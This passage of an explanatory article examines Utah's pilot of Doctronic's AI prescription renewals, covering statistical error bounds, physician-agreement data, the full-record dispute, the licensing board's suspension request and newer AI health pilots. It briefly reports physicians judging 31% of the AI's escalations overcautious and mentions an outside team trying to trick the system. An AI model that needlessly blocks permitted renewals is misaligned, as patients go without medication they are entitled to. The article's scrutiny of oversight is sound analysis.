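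The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often the AI and the physicians agree, but sets no score the AI must reach. The state has said Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase, so officials must judge whether it has done so.

### What 250 patients can show

If physicians find no serious error among the first 250 patients, counting one renewal for each, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, the chance of 250 renewals in a row without a serious error would be about 5% (0.988^250). Statisticians can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases, here 3 ÷ 250. An error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

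The limit for any one kind of drug is much higher. For example, five of the 192 drugs prevent clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, only six or seven of the 250 renewals would be for those five. Seven renewals without a serious error are compatible with a true serious-error rate of up to about 35%. Politico's version of the plan, with 250 prescriptions in each class, would have lowered the limit to 1.2% for these drugs too.

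If phase two also produced no serious errors, the overall limit would fall to 0.24% (3 ÷ 1,250). But these calculations assume that reviewers catch every serious error, and the limits double if they catch half.

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The tuned version could make errors that the more cautious one avoided, so the state should restart the count after a substantial change. Michelle Mello of Stanford has similarly warned of vendors changing a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it received at the start, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

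### The first five months

In May 2026 the state released results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as overdue laboratory work. For every 100 requests, the published percentages work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | Agreed (91%) | 65.5 |
| Renew | Wanted more information (9%) | 6.5 |
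| Escalate | Agreed (69%) | 19.3 |
| Escalate | Thought it overcautious (31%) | 8.7 |

The 6.5 requests for more information matter most for phase two, when those renewals would reach the pharmacy before anyone asked for the information. The requests aren't necessarily errors, because a physician who asks for a recent laboratory result may find that it is normal.

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and usually approved the renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This method favors the AI, because getting second opinions only on disputed cases can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Another physician might have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved.

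The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. This is a primed check, and it can also miss gaps in that information. If the chatbot never asked about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention a new drug, the interview will still look complete to the reviewer. Under the agreement, reviewers are supposed to assess how accurately the AI took the medication history, but they need another source to do that, such as the patient's chart or a phone call.

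Doctronic's earlier evidence was even less relevant. In the company's comparison of 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, though its top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while renewing a heart drug depends on what has changed since the last visit. Physicians in the pilot also agreed with the AI less often.

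Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had found no serious incidents after about three months, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users, and hard stops block controlled substances. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

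### The dispute over the full record

Critics objected that Doctronic could renew a drug without seeing the patient's full medical record. A full record includes laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge summaries, none of which are in Surescripts data.

This gap could affect the 78-year-old woman whose physicians stopped her apixaban because of a bleeding ulcer. Her old prescription might still look active in Surescripts. If she asked Doctronic for a renewal, the AI would rely on her to mention the ulcer, while her discharge summary, if accurate, would record that the drug had been stopped and why.

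The office set out three options in its memorandum. Option A would require Doctronic to obtain the record or hold a free telehealth appointment before the AI could renew a prescription. Option B, which the office recommended, would require Doctronic to suggest both and note the patient's reason for declining. Option C would change nothing.

The main argument for option B is access. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so they may have no regular doctor's record to retrieve. A patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug that prevents strokes. The office also points out that human prescribers often work without full records. Telehealth physicians renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's records.

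However, an emergency refill is meant to tide a patient over, usually for 30 days, while Doctronic can renew for 90 days and then renew again. The office concedes that past records are most informative in chronic disease, which the pilot treats, but replies that the pilot's drug list already excludes the drugs for which a record would matter most. That claim is hard to reconcile with the office's proposal, in the same memorandum, to require laboratory results for three anti-clotting drugs and a diuretic that are on the list.

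A compromise would be to require the record only for drugs whose safety depends on test results and use option B for the rest. Patients without a record could have the free appointment and a blood test. Retrieving records may be getting easier. In August 2026, a CMS page featured a Doctronic service that gathers a patient's records from different providers without separate logins. The state's slides list "improved" record requirements without details.

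### Calls to suspend the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and decide whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

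The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main reason was that a physician still approved every renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle made the same point, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The state also said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it invited the board to help examine the data. The reply is persuasive about phase one, but the board's concern applies mainly to the later phases, when physicians will no longer approve renewals in advance.

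The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the suspension and doubted that even the existing review was enough, since physicians under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the AI recommends. It wanted records of when physicians override the AI. The American College of Physicians (2026) separately objected in June that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence, including evidence on whether the tool misses important problems.

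Responsibility for injuries was also unclear. Doctronic had malpractice insurance, but its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for AI renewals. According to the state's slides, the terms have since changed.

Federal regulation remains unsettled. The FDA told Politico in January that the matter was outside its purview, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell AP whether they had sought its permission. The exemption for decision-support software covers tools that advise a professional, so it is a poor fit for a system that sends renewals directly to the pharmacy.

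The criticism changed how the state runs the pilot. In March there were no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state has since begun one, set up a working group with the board and recruited outside clinicians and researchers as advisers. Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the launch, although AP had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

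### New pilots and two health systems

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more clinical pilots with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI renews existing prescriptions, much like Doctronic. Expect Fitness drafts pelvic-floor exercise plans, which physical therapists review at first. Both need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. The state has also set up a pilot with Legion Health for renewing psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says a shortage leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care.

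The third new pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI issues new prescriptions. Nolla Health's app scans the patient's face, scores the acne and chooses a treatment. According to HealthDay, a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release, for the next 400 in weekly batches after release, and at least 10% each month from then on.

Nolla's first phase is shorter than Doctronic's, but it covers only eight creams and gels, so it averages 12.5 patients per drug, compared with 1.3 for Doctronic's original list. The most likely side effects of Nolla's drugs are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see for themselves. Nolla also met with the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews, so the company isn't the only judge of its own product.

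Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have signed broader agreements to test AI tools and report the results to the state, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Intermountain's strategy chief expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035 and sees AI as a way to cope with the shortage. University of Utah Health's innovation chief stressed keeping a human in the loop. Both systems hold many of their patients' laboratory results and discharge summaries. If either tests AI renewals, the software could check those records first, and physicians who don't work for the vendor could review the software's decisions.
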